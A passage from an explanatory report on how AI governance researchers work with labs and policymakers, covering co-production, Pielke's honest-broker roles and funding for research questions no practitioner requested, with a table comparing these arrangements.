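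The workshop's effects on attitudes are encouraging but uncertain. One participant wrote afterwards of seeing governance "less like a necessary evil", but seven of the eight agreed that it competes with improving the product for time and resources. The study had no comparison group and followed the work for only eight weeks. Participants gave their opinions to a colleague whose job was to make governance succeed, and the survey could not be fully anonymous because there were so few of them. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos say that an outside co-facilitator and a second author with no ties to the company reduced this problem but did not remove it. The study also did not test whether the planned tasks would satisfy a regulator.

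### Relationships with policymakers

In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) study the same problem in government, focusing on sociotechnical research, which examines a technology together with the people and institutions around it. People often tell sociotechnical researchers to "translate" their findings for policymakers. Drawing on two case studies, Oduro and colleagues argue that this advice overlooks how policymaking works, and that the research becomes embedded in AI governance through meaningful relationships.

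Two cases can show how a relationship brought research into policy, but not whether relationships do so more often than good briefings. The Brazilian mayors who adopted reminder letters after a 45-minute session had no lasting relationship with the researchers. Their decision was easy, though. A contested AI rule goes through many drafts, so an official may need someone to call each time the text changes. But experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that industry also gains influence through private dinners and friendships, and a researcher who depends on an official's trust may hesitate to publish something that damages it.

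GlobalPOL, a network of AI policy researchers, is trying to build such relationships on a larger scale. It began with a November 2024 summit in Stockholm, organised by the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Participants wrote the *Roadmap for AI policy research* (Dignum, Régis and colleagues, 2024), which treats theory and fundamental rights as evidence alongside data. Digital Watch's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) records the network's launch in June 2025. Virginia Dignum listed research priorities including governance across borders, ways to measure AI's benefits and risks, foresight, participatory research and the needs of particular sectors. She also wanted researchers to ask a "question zero", whether AI is the best option at all. Companies selling AI and officials with a budget to spend on it have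 little reason to commission research on that question.

The planned actions mostly bring people together, through fellowships, staff and student exchanges, an annual summit and policy briefs. Alayande, a researcher who reflected on the Stockholm summit for the Global Center on AI Governance, also recommends placing researchers inside governments. He reports that involving officials in research is controversial because some researchers fear it would compromise their neutrality. At the launch, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson warned that a single global governance structure would probably be captured. A single research agenda carries the same risk, since anyone wanting to steer the field would need to influence only that agenda. It is too early to know whether officials will use the research that GlobalPOL's roadmap encourages.

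### What co-production costs

Oliver and colleagues accept that co-production can be valuable, but they doubt that it deserves its popularity. Very few evaluations show what it does to research or policy, and it has costs:

- It takes time and money to bring busy people together, and skill to stop the loudest from dominating.
- Disagreements with partners can cause stress and burnout, and the work often falls to junior researchers, women and people of colour.
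- Partners may ask questions that are dull or too local to publish, or use the research to justify decisions they have already made.
- They may press researchers to frame the findings in a certain way, or stop them from publishing.
- Officials take a risk when they admit uncertainty or mistakes, and may feel used if researchers ignore what they say.
- If the public comes to see researchers as one more lobby group, scholars who never co-produced anything also lose trust.

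Oliver and colleagues base the list partly on their own experience and do not measure how often each problem occurs, so the evidence for the drawbacks is not much stronger than the evidence for the benefits. Some forms take little staff time. The startup's workshop took only 12 hours, excluding preparation and follow-up.

Their advice on when to co-produce is more useful than the list. They favour it when researchers need practitioners' cooperation, few interests conflict and the aim is to learn how best to carry out a policy. They advise less co-production when people dispute the policy, when officials are responsible for its success, or when the aim is to learn whether it works. Incident reporting under SB 53 raises both kinds of question. Researchers studying how to get a warning from an engineer to a lawyer in three days should work with the lab, which knows its own procedures and wants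 an answer. Researchers studying whether the reporting duty leads labs to search less thoroughly for incidents should keep more distance.

Williams, Sarre and colleagues (2020), in *Lost in the shadows*, replied that Oliver and colleagues were blaming co-production for bad practice. Williams and colleagues argued that the term should describe work in which patients, service users or marginalised citizens share power with researchers, including over the choice of questions. They also objected to reserving co-production for uncontested policies, because the people a policy affects may be the ones who would contest it.

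Williams and colleagues accept in their reply that concerns about collaboration between researchers and professionals are legitimate, and deny only that the same concerns apply to patients. Their reply therefore offers little support for researchers who work with labs. By their definition, the startup's workshop was not co-production, since nobody who used the product took part. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos call it "expert collaboration" for a similar reason. In AI governance, a closer match to co-production with patients would be for researchers and claimants to design a study of automated welfare decisions together. Claimants might have asked why Robodebt required them to disprove a debt. They have less money and influence than a lab, so the risk of capture is smaller, although a researcher can still grow too attached to a partner's cause.

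### Advocates and honest brokers

Researchers who work closely with practitioners have to decide whether to recommend a policy. *The Honest Broker* (2007), by the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., distinguishes four roles and illustrates them with a visitor who asks where to eat. A pure scientist supplies facts about nutrition and takes no interest in the choice. A science arbiter answers the visitor's factual questions, such as which restaurants are open. An issue advocate narrows the options by recommending one restaurant. An honest broker widens or clarifies the options by describing the city's restaurants, and lets the visitor choose.

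The roles lead to different research questions. Suppose California's legislators are deciding how to check labs' safety claims. A pure scientist might study how models hide their reasoning, whether or not that helps the legislators. A science arbiter would take a question from them, such as how long an evaluator needs to find a universal jailbreak. An advocate for compulsory audits would work out how to draft the requirement and what harm the lack of audits has done. An honest broker would compare audits with state inspectors, compulsory insurance and stricter liability, and look for options that nobody had proposed. The arbiter can therefore take every question from practitioners, but the broker cannot, because the practitioners' list of options may be too short.

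Pielke thought that the first two roles suit decisions in which people share a goal and the facts are fairly certain, such as whether to take shelter from an approaching tornado. Facts cannot settle a dispute about values, such as abortion, so a researcher who wants to be involved in one must choose between advocacy and brokering. He objected most to "stealth" advocates, who promote a policy while claiming only to report the science. AI governance involves both types of decision. Most people would want a lab to report stolen model weights quickly, but they disagree about whether officials should be able to shut a model down.

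Brokering is hard because no list of options is complete, and shortening one requires judgement. Pielke thought that groups with varied expertise and views could do it better than individuals. Officials may also have narrowed the options before they invite anyone. In *AI policymaking as drama*, two researchers who took part in consultations in Britain and Canada describe their own roles as often ambivalent, amid public talk full of hype and claims that AI is inevitable. A broker who joins such a consultation without asking Dignum's question zero may only lend credibility to the remaining options. An open advocate at least lets readers know what to discount. Both advocates and brokers need someone to pay for work that no official requested.

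### Money for questions nobody asked

A funder can reserve part of its budget for questions that no practitioner has raised. The US Department of Energy's national laboratories mostly work on the government's problems, but they have a scheme that lets their scientists propose their own projects. Congress caps it at a small percentage of each laboratory's budget. Managers still choose among the proposals, so a scientist whose idea annoys them may be no better off.

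If the committee that ranks practitioners' requests for AI governance research also awards the money reserved for unrequested projects, it will tend to pick those that look most like requested ones. The Health Research Council of New Zealand avoids some of this in its Explorer Grants for untested ideas. Its reviewers check only whether a proposal is exploratory and workable, and the council then draws the winners at random. A lottery also makes it harder for a funder to favour researchers it finds convenient, though it cannot help people who never apply.

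Budgets reserved for unrequested research are easy to cut because most of the projects will look like failures. If a funder supports two such projects a year and each has a 10% chance of proving important (both numbers are invented), the chance that at least one has done so is 19% after one year (1 − 0.9²) and 65% after five (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A funder that reviewed the projects after one year would probably find that none had proved important, so it should commit the money for several years and judge the projects together.

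The table shows which failures each arrangement addresses. "Main aim" marks the failure an arrangement targets most directly, and "helps" marks one it makes less likely.

| Arrangement | A client hides a result | A payer favours convenient researchers | A company withholds evidence | Nobody asks the question | Nobody uses the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication guarantee | Main aim | – | – | – | – |
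| Pooled or levied funding | Helps | Main aim | – | Helps | – |
| Disclosure rules | – | Makes it visible | – | – | – |
| Access rights and protection for testers | Helps | Helps | Main aim | – | – |
| Co-production | – | – | Helps | – | Main aim |
| Reserved budget | – | Helps, if a lottery picks the winners | – | Main aim | – |
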